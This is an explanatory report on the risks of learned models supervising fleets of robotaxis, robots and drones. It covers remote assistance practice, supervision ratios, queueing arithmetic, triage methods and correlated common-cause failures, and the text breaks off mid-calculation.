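# Risks of learned models that supervise fleets of autonomous systems

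## What supervising a fleet means, and where learned models enter

A fleet is a group of autonomous machines or software agents that one operator runs, usually on the same software. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) are the best-known example, but warehouse robots, drones and software agents that carry out tasks on computers also work in fleets. Each member does most of its work alone, but a supervisor still has to watch for trouble, decide which member gets help first, approve or refuse unusual actions, and assign work. People or software that follows rules written by programmers can do this. A learned supervisor is a model trained on data that does part or all of it.

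Robotaxi companies have given the fullest public account of fleet supervision. In February 2026 United States Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote workers help vehicles on the road. His office later reported that the companies still rely on these workers to get vehicles through difficult situations. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described its arrangements in a letter to him, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo. Because the companies were trying to reassure a critic, the letters are better evidence of how the systems should work than of how often they fail. Aurora, May Mobility and Waymo gave no figure for how often their vehicles request help.

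### One request, from question to answer

Remote assistance is advice or information sent to a vehicle from a distance while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes both definitions from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Under SAE's wording, assistance starts when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. Waymo's cars also request assistance when they could confidently continue without an answer.

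Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a robotaxi that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The driving software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends the question to a human agent. The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. The whole exchange takes seconds, including the time the agent needs to look and reply, and little of that is transmission. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

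Cars do different things in those seconds. Motional described a vehicle that stops safely, then sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation MITRE, reports that developers have so far described a complete stop as the normal condition for giving help. Waymo's software keeps working on its question while it waits, and the company says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies.

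Stopping can create a new danger, for example when a truck halts in a motorway lane. Rudin and colleagues therefore suggest that the truck slow down in stages while a person studies the scene, and pull over if no answer comes in time. Similarly, Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody responds. Such a manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Some risk can remain in this state, since a car that has stopped safely for its passengers may still be blocking everyone behind it.

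The agent may answer by confirming the vehicle's own plan, identifying an object, naming a lane, or drawing a new path around an obstacle. The driving software then checks the answer against what its sensors currently detect. Waymo gave the senator the example of a car that delayed a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility likewise wrote that its driving system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) includes a last stage, described by experts, in which the person watches the vehicle carry out the confirmed path and can still step in before the two disconnect. If none of this works, a crew drives out to fetch the car.

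### Advice and authority

In the sequence above, the supervisor only advises. A supervisor with authority gives answers that the machine obeys, and a few robotaxi functions come close to that. Tesla lets its remote workers take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is traveling at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

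The vehicle's right to refuse works well against errors that its sensors can catch, such as a path with a cyclist in it, but much less well when the error concerns what the vehicle asked about. For example, a car that cannot tell which lane the cones close has little to check the answer against.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, similarly argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that remote workers perform part of the driving task and share responsibility for its safety, because they help decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus or whether a traffic light is red. He objects to company letters that treat the computer as solely responsible. His argument seems right for questions of fact like these, but weaker when a worker suggests a path, because the software can check for obstacles independently. These advisers are all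 people, but it is a fairly safe inference that a learned model in their role would have the same hidden authority, because the vehicle would be no better able to check its answers.

A second distinction is when the supervisor gets involved. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machines act unless a person watching them steps in. Robotaxi assistance doesn't fit neatly into either category. A Motional agent who approves a plan is in the loop for that one manoeuvre, but nobody approves anything for the rest of the trip. At Waymo, nobody continuously watches a particular car, so there is often no person on the loop in the strict sense. The driving software determines when a person gets involved, so much depends on whether it detects that it needs help.

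### Monitoring: misses and false alarms

Supervision consists of four jobs, the first of which is monitoring, or detecting trouble. A monitor can miss real trouble or raise a false alarm when there is none. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, unless it also gets better at distinguishing real trouble from normal operation.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard in a large fleet. Suppose the vehicles make 10,000 manoeuvres in a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 109 alerts, of which roughly 100 are false, so a person checking them finds real danger in only about 8%.

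Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* describes the same trade-off in the vehicle's decision to ask for help. Asking too often takes up staff time and delays trips, while failing to ask risks the vehicle doing something dangerous under automated control. Koopman warns that counting requests can harm safety if managers press for a lower count. If Waymo's figure is right and the software resolves most of its requests before a reply arrives, most requests were false alarms in a loose sense. They are little burden, though, and a company that stopped sending them might also lose some that mattered.

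Timing is also difficult, because an earlier warning rests on a less certain prediction. Rudin and colleagues describe a simulator study by Hoffman, Perret and Zeghal in which an experimental autopilot interface warned pilots of a conflict with another aircraft either 6 or 10 minutes ahead. The pilots resolved every scenario comfortably with both settings but preferred 10 minutes, which let them watch for up to four minutes to see whether the other aircraft would give way. The investigators also noted that looking too far ahead produces too many false alarms. The same trade-off may apply to robotaxis, but the numbers do not, because the supervisors in the study were people with an automated warning and robotaxi requests play out in seconds.

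In robotaxi fleets, the first alert usually comes from the vehicle's own driving software, so the vehicle is checking itself. The layer above is staff with dashboards, maps and data feeds from every vehicle. Learned monitors for this layer exist at least as designs. Aniculaesei and colleagues, whose work Rudin and colleagues summarise, present a system that recognises when a vehicle has met a situation unlike those in its training, and then gradually passes decisions to a remote assistant. The model determines only that a person is needed, and that person still makes the decisions.

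### Triage, approval and coordination

Triage means deciding whose request comes first. Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to organise an operations centre. Each worker can have a fixed set of vehicles, which lets the worker keep track of them, or a common queue can send each request to the next free worker, who must then understand the scene with no prior context. Waymo pools its workers, and its system matches each request with an available agent who holds the right certification. Tesla's workers watch a queue of requests and connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns it. Neither company describes this software as learned, and this kind of matching doesn't need a trained model.

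The order in which a worker attends to vehicles matters when many need attention at once. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* follows a worker at the Chinese company Pony.ai through a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025. The cars' fallback systems brought them to the side of the road, and for several hours she moved from one to the next, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. A learned model could have ranked those cars, for example by how dangerous each stopping place was. Rudin and colleagues make a similar but untested proposal, a database of past incident locations that an operator could use to train a model to direct a worker's attention to a vehicle before it reaches a known trouble spot.

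Approval is the supervisory task that people have held on to most firmly. May Mobility's human agents approve choices that could take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. At Pony.ai, when a car detects an ambulance behind it and proposes to move aside, a worker judges whether the plan is appropriate. For software agents, the natural learned counterpart is a classifier, a model that allows or refuses each proposed action, such as deleting a file or making a payment, before it runs. A miss is a harmful action that the classifier allows, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. The classifier has authority, rather than just an advisory role, provided that the agent cannot bypass it.

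Coordination covers who goes where and who does what, and here learned models have the most data to work with. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, presents a family of models trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses. It compares four designs, which differ in how they represent a crowded floor:

- The robot-centric model works from the neighbourhood around each single robot.
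- The robot-floor model relates the robots to the warehouse floor, using the attention mechanism common in language models.
- The image-floor model treats the whole fleet as an image with several layers of information.
- The graph-floor model represents the spatial relations as a network of connected points and tracks how they change over time.

Amazon's researchers compared the designs on prediction tasks and found that two of them made effective use of more data as the models grew. Good predictions should help a planner route robots away from a jam before it forms. But the planner must still turn those predictions into commands, and accurate forecasting does not establish that the resulting routes are safer or even faster. *DeepFleet* is therefore good evidence that a model can learn the behaviour of a very large fleet, but only indirect evidence about what happens when such a model directs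 one. A model that divided a search area among drones would also be directing a fleet, with the added problem that a drone cannot simply stop where it is when the plan goes wrong.

Coordination can also affect more cars at once than the other three jobs. An answer about cones affects one car, but an instruction about the map can affect the whole fleet. Staff at an operations centre can already close an area to every car by drawing an avoidance zone. A single decision like this, made by a person or a model, can prevent or cause many incidents.

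### Has any operator automated the answers?

In robotaxi fleets, people still approve unusual manoeuvres and respond to queries from the vehicles. They share monitoring and triage with software, which also does much of the coordination. For instance, Pony.ai's dispatch system sent cars towards transport hubs as crowds left a series of concerts in Guangzhou in 2026. Waymo had about 70 people on duty for about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, so most of the fleet already had no human attention at any given moment.

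Under SAE's definition, only a human can give remote assistance, so a model that answered a vehicle's question would not be giving it. Shi and colleagues keep to this human-only reading for now, but note that future concepts may include an automated remote operator.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, outlines a two-part driving system in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). The fast part handles reflexes and safety, and the slow part reasons about the whole scene. The slow part is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. It guides the planner but does not control the vehicle, and one of its stated purposes is to avoid relying on human teleoperators for every unusual case. According to a transcript of Mobileye's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the car could also consult much larger models in the cloud when needed, and these could eventually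 replace a human teleoperator in many cases.

An on-board model is part of one vehicle, but if it moved to the cloud, many vehicles could query it, and it would then be a learned supervisor in the full sense. Mobileye treats this slow reasoning as not critical to safety, and gives the example of realising that the car should not overtake a policeman but wait or take another route. Koopman's school bus example gives reason to doubt that slow reasoning can be separated so cleanly from safety, since a wrong reading of a scene can lead to a dangerous manoeuvre that the fast part does not detect as dangerous and so does not stop.

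All of this is still a plan. Mobileye said on an earlier call that robotaxis today have a human teleoperator to resolve issues, and it set 2029 and beyond as the target for systems that don't need one. The robotaxi business that Mobileye itself intends to run also includes teleoperation infrastructure.

People's answers are also entering the vehicles through training. Motional wrote that plans its agents have reviewed can become training data for the driving system. Help with unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now. We can't tell from these shares how far the total number fell, but they suggest that some human answers become learned behaviour even when no model acts as a supervisor.

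Whether a learned model should act as supervisor depends on whether it lowers average risk and whether it makes rare large failures more likely. It could do both. Suppose human agents err once in 1,000 answers and a model errs once in 2,000. The model halves the average error rate, but if its errors cluster on one unusual scene and the whole fleet meets that scene on the same evening, hundreds of vehicles may get the same wrong answer within minutes. People who share training and instructions also make similar mistakes, so this is a difference of degree. Error rates over many ordinary requests can show whether the model lowers average risk. Assessing the risk of large failures requires evidence from days when many vehicles run into the same trouble at once, and a supervisor could work well for years before such a day arrives.

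## Theory: how many machines one supervisor can handle

Waymo's staffing figures for February 2026 give a supervision ratio, the number of machines per human supervisor on duty, of roughly 43 to 1. Whether that is enough people depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long the help takes and, above all, how many need it at the same moment. Researchers developed the theory for human supervisors, but its formulas contain only times and rates, so most of it should also apply to a learned supervisor once we know how fast that supervisor works.

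### Fan-out

The simplest theory uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably while nobody attends to it, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich assume that a neglected robot becomes less effective over time, and they define neglect time as ending when its effectiveness falls below the lowest acceptable level. In their toy example, a robot travels in a set direction until it meets a tree or a rock, so its neglect time is shorter where obstacles are denser.

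One machine's full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the supervisor is busy only during the second part. The machine therefore takes up this share of the supervisor's time:

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out, the largest number of machines one supervisor can handle before performance falls, is the inverse:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

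A robot that runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person could handle 10 of them. An operator can raise this number, called fan-out, by making the machines more independent or by making help quicker, but improving one can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that reasons from instructions written in formal logic. It may run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person has less free time than before.

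Neglect time proved hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. This overestimated how long users left robots alone, because users redirected robots when they saw dead ends ahead and assigned short tasks when they didn't trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided it by interaction time to estimate how many robots one person could handle. A car is moving almost all the time its driver is steering, so its activity time and interaction time are nearly equal and a person can drive only one car.

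They also split interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to help, getting to know its situation, solving the problem, and giving the command. The first two should take longer with a larger fleet, since there are more robots to look over and more varied situations to switch between. Fan-out measured on five robots therefore probably overestimates fan-out for fifty. Software that assigns requests, as Waymo's does, removes most of the choosing.

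Designers still use the formula as a first guess. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, found in pilot tests that a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds on average. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, fan-out would be about 7. The study then tested people with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

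### Time lost to waiting

The basic formula leaves out the time a machine spends waiting for a person to start helping. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With no waiting, this is the same formula as before. If the robot that runs for 9 minutes has to wait 2 minutes for its 1 minute of help, fan-out drops from 10 to 4.

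A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of wait in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Each participant used one of four decision aids, all ordinary software. Including these waits in the estimate lowered the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by between 36% and 67%, depending on the aid. Failure to notice accounted for most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

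The most automated aid kept the human on the loop: it armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Capacity with this aid was still 36% lower than predicted. The worst results came from an aid that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Its users focused on perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the finding that advice can take up attention is relevant to any learned assistant.

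Including queueing time in this formula counts the same minute against two drones, because the supervisor is working on one while the other waits in the queue. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, and waits measured with four drones are weak evidence of how long waits would be with forty. In a robotaxi fleet, where the vehicles themselves request help, queueing should account for a larger share of the waiting.

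### Queues

Waiting times can be calculated from the size of the fleet using queueing theory. Multiplying the number of requests that arrive per minute by the minutes each one takes gives the average number of busy agents. Dividing that by the number of agents on duty gives the share who are busy.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, gives a simple example of this calculation. A robot practising with test tubes needed 42 seconds of human help in a run of 1,365 seconds, or about 3% of one person's time, so ten such robots would keep one operator busy 31% of the time. For the other three tasks, the figure was between 8.5% and 24%. This is an extrapolation from one robot, and the paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait for help.

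That warning matters because waits grow much faster than the busy share. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary in the standard (exponential) way, the average wait for a single agent is:

wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

When an agent is busy half the time, callers wait an average of one handling time. At 90% busy, the average wait is 9 handling times, and at 99% it is 99. Near full load, the agent has almost no idle time to clear a backlog, so requests from one random cluster are still waiting when the next cluster arrives.

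Waits are much shorter in large teams, because somebody is usually about to finish. When a team of 10 shares one queue and is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 0.7 times the average handling time. For a team of 70 it is about 0.04 times, or less than 3 seconds if an answer takes a minute. But people may not be able to work well when they are that busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A learned supervisor wouldn't tire in this way, but requests would still queue for it in the same way.

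Assigning only a few machines to each supervisor doesn't guarantee short waits. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) includes a scenario with about three trucks for each remote driver, in which queueing still accounted for about 60% of the average truck's waiting time. Even three trucks per driver can be too many, because driving a truck remotely occupies a person for far longer than answering a question does.

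### A worked example: 800 vehicles in trouble

The following example uses a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and 70 human agents, close to Waymo's figures. The request rates and the handling time are assumptions. A vehicle normally runs for 120 minutes between requests, and each answer takes 1 minute. (Waymo describes exchanges that take seconds, so 1 minute may be too long for a routine question, but it seems reasonable for a confusing scene.)

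1. **A normal day.** Each vehicle's cycle lasts 121 minutes, so the fleet sends 3,000 / 121, or about 25 requests a minute. At 1 minute each, they keep about 25 of the 70 agents busy. Waits are negligible.
2. **The demand in an emergency.** Now 800 vehicles can run for only 5 minutes between requests, perhaps because a blackout has put out the traffic lights, as has happened to a real robotaxi fleet. Without any waiting, they would send 800 / 6 = 133.3 requests a minute. The other 2,200 would send 2,200 / 121 = 18.2. Meeting this demand would take about 151 agents, more than twice the number on duty.
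3. **The wait.** The 70 agents can give only 70 answers a minute, so a queue builds. A vehicle standing in the queue sends no new requests, and the queue stops growing once the whole fleet sends just 70 a minute. If W is the wait in minutes, that happens when 800 / (6 + W) + 2,200 / (121 + W) = 70. The solution is W ≈ 9.1.
4. **The vehicles left standing.** An affected vehicle now drives for 5 minutes, waits for 9.1 and gets help for 1. It spends 9.1 of every 15.1 minutes waiting, so about 480 of the 800 are waiting at any moment. About 150 of the other 2,200 are waiting too, because they share the queue.
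5. **A learned assistant.** Suppose that a model drafts the answers and halves the handling time to 30 seconds. The same agents can now give 140 answers a minute. The equation becomes 800 / (5.5 + W) + 2,200 / (120.5 + W) = 140, and the wait falls to about 1.1 minutes. About 130 of the 800 are waiting.

These are averages after the queue has settled. If all 800 vehicles made their first requests at the same moment, the last would wait more than 11 minutes.

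Halving the handling time cuts the wait by a factor of about eight, because it moves the team from far beyond its capacity to slightly beyond it. An affected vehicle is then stopped for about 1.6 minutes in total, the same as if the team had called in another 70 agents. On a normal day, the assistant would save each vehicle only half a minute. Most of its benefit for waiting times therefore comes on rare bad days, when the scenes may also be least like its training data.

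Errors would quickly cancel that gain. If one answer in five fails to resolve the problem and the vehicle has to rejoin the queue, the average stop rises from 1.6 minutes to about 3.5, even when none of the failed answers is dangerous. The example also leaves out that hundreds of stationary cars would block roads and probably cause new requests, so the real waits could be longer.

A model that answered without human help could run in many copies at once. If the computers and the network kept up, the queue would nearly disappear, and the main risk would be wrong answers instead of slow ones. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since people give every answer in the example.

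### Supervising only when danger is possible

An operator can also reduce demand by calling a human supervisor only when an accident is physically possible. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, analyzed this approach for self-driving cars merging onto a highway. In their model, the supervisor takes control of the car for the merge, which is remote driving rather than remote assistance. A fixed rule, rather than a learned model, decides when to call the supervisor.

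The rule uses reachability, meaning the set of places a vehicle could get to within a given time. The farthest that a car can travel is:

distance = speed × time + ½ × maximum acceleration × time²

For instance, a car going 30 metres per second that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared can cover at most 162.5 metres in 5 seconds. If the merging car and at least one car on the highway could both reach the merge point in that time, the rule calls a supervisor. Otherwise, no collision between them can happen there in that time, and the car merges without a supervisor.

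A merge can't wait in a queue. The model therefore treats any car that finds all supervisors busy as unsupervised, and calculates how often this happens with a formula that telephone engineers have long used for blocked calls. With k supervisors and an average load of a (the arrival rate times the handling time), the share of requests that find nobody free is:

(a^k / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k/k!)

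The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. The paper also requires them to arrive more slowly than a single supervisor could handle them, but the formula holds without this condition, which would make large teams pointless.

Cooperation between cars reduces the supervisors' load further. A connected car can send the merging car its future position, which removes uncertainty, and can slow down to hold back the human drivers behind it. In one example where 30% of vehicles were autonomous, a team of supervisors covered just over 90% of the merges that needed them without cooperation, and 99.9999% with it.

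In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) then applied the reachability rule to simulated traffic at 1,097 merge points in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. They rebuilt the traffic from road-sensor counts for Wednesday, August 1, 2018, and varied the share of autonomous cars and how well those cars cooperated. Together, cooperation and the reachability rule cut the peak number of supervisors by 99.3% to 99.8% compared with one supervisor per vehicle.

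Most of this reduction of over 99% comes from assuming that cars need no help between merges. In Los Angeles County with half the cars autonomous, one supervisor per vehicle would take 10,181 people at the peak. Supervising every merge, and nothing else, would take 60, a cut of 99.4%. The reachability rule lowers the number to 48, and cooperation lowers it further to 36. Across all the scenarios, the rule and cooperation together saved between 34% and 73% relative to supervising every merge.

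Other assumptions also make small teams look sufficient. The 2024 study assumes that supervisors take over within 5 seconds, go straight from one merge to the next and take no breaks. To support the 5-second window, it cites a review of 129 experiments in which over 80% of average takeover times were under 5 seconds. It also cites a report that Cruise, a robotaxi company, answered 98% of its remote assistance sessions within three seconds. Neither figure comes from people taking over one unfamiliar merge after another for a whole shift. The simulated day was also chosen to be an ordinary weekday.

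Hickert and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the reachability rule with a predictive model. A learned trigger might request help less often, because the rule requests it for many collisions that are possible but very unlikely. However, the learned trigger would lose the rule's main strength, which is that the rule never misses a possible collision at the merge point if its assumptions hold.

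### When the regions need help together

The 2024 study also found that one team covering all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and that the difference grew as the required reliability rose. Demand rarely peaks in the counties at the same time, so idle supervisors in one county can help when another is busy.

In a hypothetical example, three regions each keep 10 supervisors busy on average, and the operator wants at most 1 request in 1,000 to arrive when no supervisor is free. By the blocked-call formula, each region needs 21 supervisors, or 63 in total. A single pool for all three needs 47. The table gives the share of requests that arrive when no supervisor is free under each arrangement, on a normal day and when demand doubles.

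| Staffing | Normal day | Demand doubles in one region | Demand doubles in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams of 21 | 0.09% | 6.6% | 13% |
| One pool of 47 | 0.10% | 3.7% | 26% |
| One pool of 63 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 6.9% |

The pool of 47 handles trouble in one region better than the separate teams do, even with 16 fewer people, but it fails twice as often as they do when all three regions are in trouble. The pool of 63 does best in every column. At least in this model, pooling itself is safe, and the danger comes from using it to cut staff.

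The spare staff a team needs, beyond the number required for its average load, is roughly proportional to how much the load varies. For three equal regions, one pooled team needs √((1 + 2r) / 3) times the spare staff of three separate teams, where r is the correlation between the regions' loads. That is 58% when the regions are independent, 82% at a correlation of 0.5, and 100%, with no saving from pooling, when the loads rise and fall together. A fleet that runs the same software everywhere could have a high correlation when spare staff are most needed, for instance after a faulty update.

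Requests can also arrive in clumps within a single region. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote centre where every call for help creates a batch of jobs. A car approaching an uncertain situation would send its data ahead, software would simulate several ways the scene could develop, and different people would answer each version before the car arrived. The paper concludes that remote centres would still need far fewer people than putting safety drivers in the cars, but that batches have a "pronounced effect" on a centre's performance.

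To estimate the size of that effect, suppose that requests keep 30 people busy on average and that another person is always available. If requests arrive singly, the number of busy people has a standard deviation of about 5.5. If they arrive in batches of 20 with the same average load, the standard deviation is about 18. A manager who staffs for three standard deviations above the average would need about 46 people in the first case and 83 in the second. Daw and colleagues mention platoons of autonomous vehicles as another source of batches, and the same mathematics would apply to robotaxis that all meet the same closed junction.

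### Deciding who gets help first

When there are too few agents, the order in which they answer matters. In the example of the 800 vehicles, suppose the agents answer the 2,200 unaffected vehicles first instead of taking everyone in turn. These vehicles need about 18 agents and hardly wait. The remaining 52 agents serve the 800, whose wait rises only from 9.1 minutes to 9.4. The total number of vehicles waiting falls from about 635 to about 490, because a minute of help gives an unaffected vehicle 120 minutes of driving and an affected one only 5. But this rule may be wrong for safety, since a vehicle stuck in a dark junction could be in much more danger than one stuck behind a parked van.

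In a real fleet every machine is in a different situation, and the best order in which to help them is hard to calculate. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models each robot as working through a series of tasks, during which it may develop a fault that only a human operator can clear. A robot with seven tasks can be in 15 states. Ten such robots can be in 15^10 combinations of states, or about 577 billion, which is too many to examine one by one to find the best allocation.

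They treat the problem as a restless bandit. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses which of several options to spend limited resources on. It is restless when the options that nobody chose keep changing too, as unattended robots do. The standard shortcut, the Whittle index, looks at one robot at a time:

- Imagine a charge for every moment that an operator spends on the robot.
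- Raise the charge until helping the robot and leaving it alone are equally good. That break-even charge is the robot's index in its current state.
- Send the available operators to the robots with the highest indices.

The method requires that raising the charge never makes it best to help in a state where it was previously best to leave the robot alone. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 randomly generated problems met this condition, depending on how heavily the calculation discounted future costs.

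In simulations small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index's costs were at most 1.13 times the lowest possible. In larger simulations, the index beat every simpler rule that Dahiya and colleagues tried. Helping stuck robots in random order did worst, partly because that rule ignores robots that are still working but likely to fail, whereas the index can send an operator to them. With nine robots and three operators, the index took about 2 millionths of a second to choose which robots to help, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

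The index is ordinary software, and it depends on two assumptions that could fail on a bad day. The first is that each robot's chances of failure and recovery, with and without help, are known. A learned model could estimate these from past records, but the estimates might be far off in an event unlike any in the records. The second is that, once operators are assigned, the robots fail and recover independently of one another. A robotaxi that blocks ten others should get help sooner than its own delay would justify, but an index calculated for one vehicle at a time can't account for that.

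Sometimes the supervisor has to go to the machine, as when a crew drives out to fetch a stranded car. Helping one robot then changes how long it takes to reach the others. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) presents a method that plans a whole route instead of picking one robot at a time. It weighs the extra distance each stuck robot could cover after a rescue against the time needed to reach it, and recalculates as conditions change. On a simulated farm, the robots finished their work sooner and with less human labour than they did under simpler methods. The method can run in real time only for fleets of moderate size.

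These methods start from a goal an engineer has written down, such as minimizing total delay. Ji and colleagues describe an alternative by Swamy and others that comes closer to a learned supervisor. A model learns from which robot a person chooses to help when there are only a few, then makes the same kind of choice for a large fleet. Engineers don't have to assign a number to every kind of trouble, but the method works only as well as the person's choices did. Someone who has looked after four robots has probably never had to choose among hundreds that stopped at once, so the model would have no example to learn from.

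## Theory: why a shared supervisor makes failures coincide

If the vehicles in a fleet failed independently, hundreds would almost never need help at the same moment. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than independence would predict, and this correlation can make such events far more common without changing the average number of failures. A shared supervisor is one possible source of correlation, because its mistakes can affect every vehicle that relies on it.

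### The same average, a wider spread

Take a fleet of N machines, each of which fails on a given day with probability p. The average number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are related. The variance, which measures how much the number swings from day to day, does depend on how they are related:

variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between the failures of any two machines. It is 0 when the machines fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. It matters so much because it applies to every pair, and a fleet of 1,000 machines contains 499,500 pairs.

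With N = 1,000 machines and a daily failure probability of p = 0.001 for each, the average is one failure a day. The standard deviation is about 1 when r, the correlation between any two machines' failures, is 0, and about 10 when r is 0.1. When r is 0.1, if one machine fails, any other has about a 10% chance of failing the same day, instead of 0.1%.

The formula gives only how much the daily number of failures varies, and several patterns could produce that variation. One pattern that fits r = 0.1 has no failures on about 100 days out of 101, and about 101 failures on the remaining day. In the independent fleet, ten or more failures in a day would happen about once in 9 million days. The correlated fleet could run for months without a failure, which might lead its operator to cut staff before the day when about 101 machines fail.

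Correlations too small to notice between two machines still matter in a fleet. Let p be each machine's chance of failing and r the correlation between any two machines' failures. If p is 0.1% and r is 0.001, one machine's failure raises another's chance of failing only to 0.2%, but the variance in the number of failures among 1,000 machines is double what it would be if failures were independent. Independent failures also make the share of the fleet that fails steadier as the fleet grows. With correlated failures, the standard deviation of that share never falls below √(r × p(1 − p)), however large the fleet. At the same p, that minimum is 1% of the fleet when r is 0.1.

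Human agents probably keep r fairly low, because one agent's misreading of a scene affects only the vehicles that agent answers. Copies of a single model share all their faults. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*, copying a component does not guarantee protection against design faults, because copies that meet the same demand fail together.

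In practice, copies rarely meet exactly the same demand. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. These computers tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many failures occur only in specific internal states that the two copies didn't share. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who slightly changed an input that had made a program fail. The program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Two robotaxis never see a dark junction from exactly the same place, so a shared model might misjudge it for one and not the other. This inference from ordinary software suggests only that r for a learned supervisor should be below 1.

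### What a backup is worth

An operator could add a second supervisor to check or replace the first. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together. The nuclear industry led the study of this problem, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling it to 1975. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as failures of multiple components due to shared root causes, such as one maintenance error repeated on every pump.

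The simplest treatment is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes it as splitting a component's failure rate into a share β that comes from common causes and a remainder that is random. If each of two supervisors fails with probability q, then approximately:

both fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Suppose q is 0.001 and β is 0.1. Both supervisors then fail together in about one in 10,000 cases, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. The backup therefore makes system failure ten times less likely, instead of a thousand times. A third supervisor would add almost no protection because, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states, a common cause in this model disables every component in the group.

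The model is useful for a quick estimate, but it requires a value for β, and there is little operating data from which to estimate β for software. It also doesn't explain why two supervisors from different companies, with no parts in common, would fail together.

### Hard situations are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that needs no shared parts. Their subject was ordinary software, but the argument applies to anything that answers questions of varying difficulty. They define the difficulty of a situation as the share of all the programs developers might have written that would get it wrong. Two teams that never communicate are like two random draws from that pool. In any one situation their programs fail independently, so both fail with a probability equal to the difficulty squared. Averaging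 over all situations gives:

both fail = mean of (difficulty²) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

A calculation that assumes independence includes only the first term on the right. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is at least as high, and the two are equal only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose that in 99% of situations a supervisor has an error rate of 0.001, and in the other 1% it has an error rate of 0.5:

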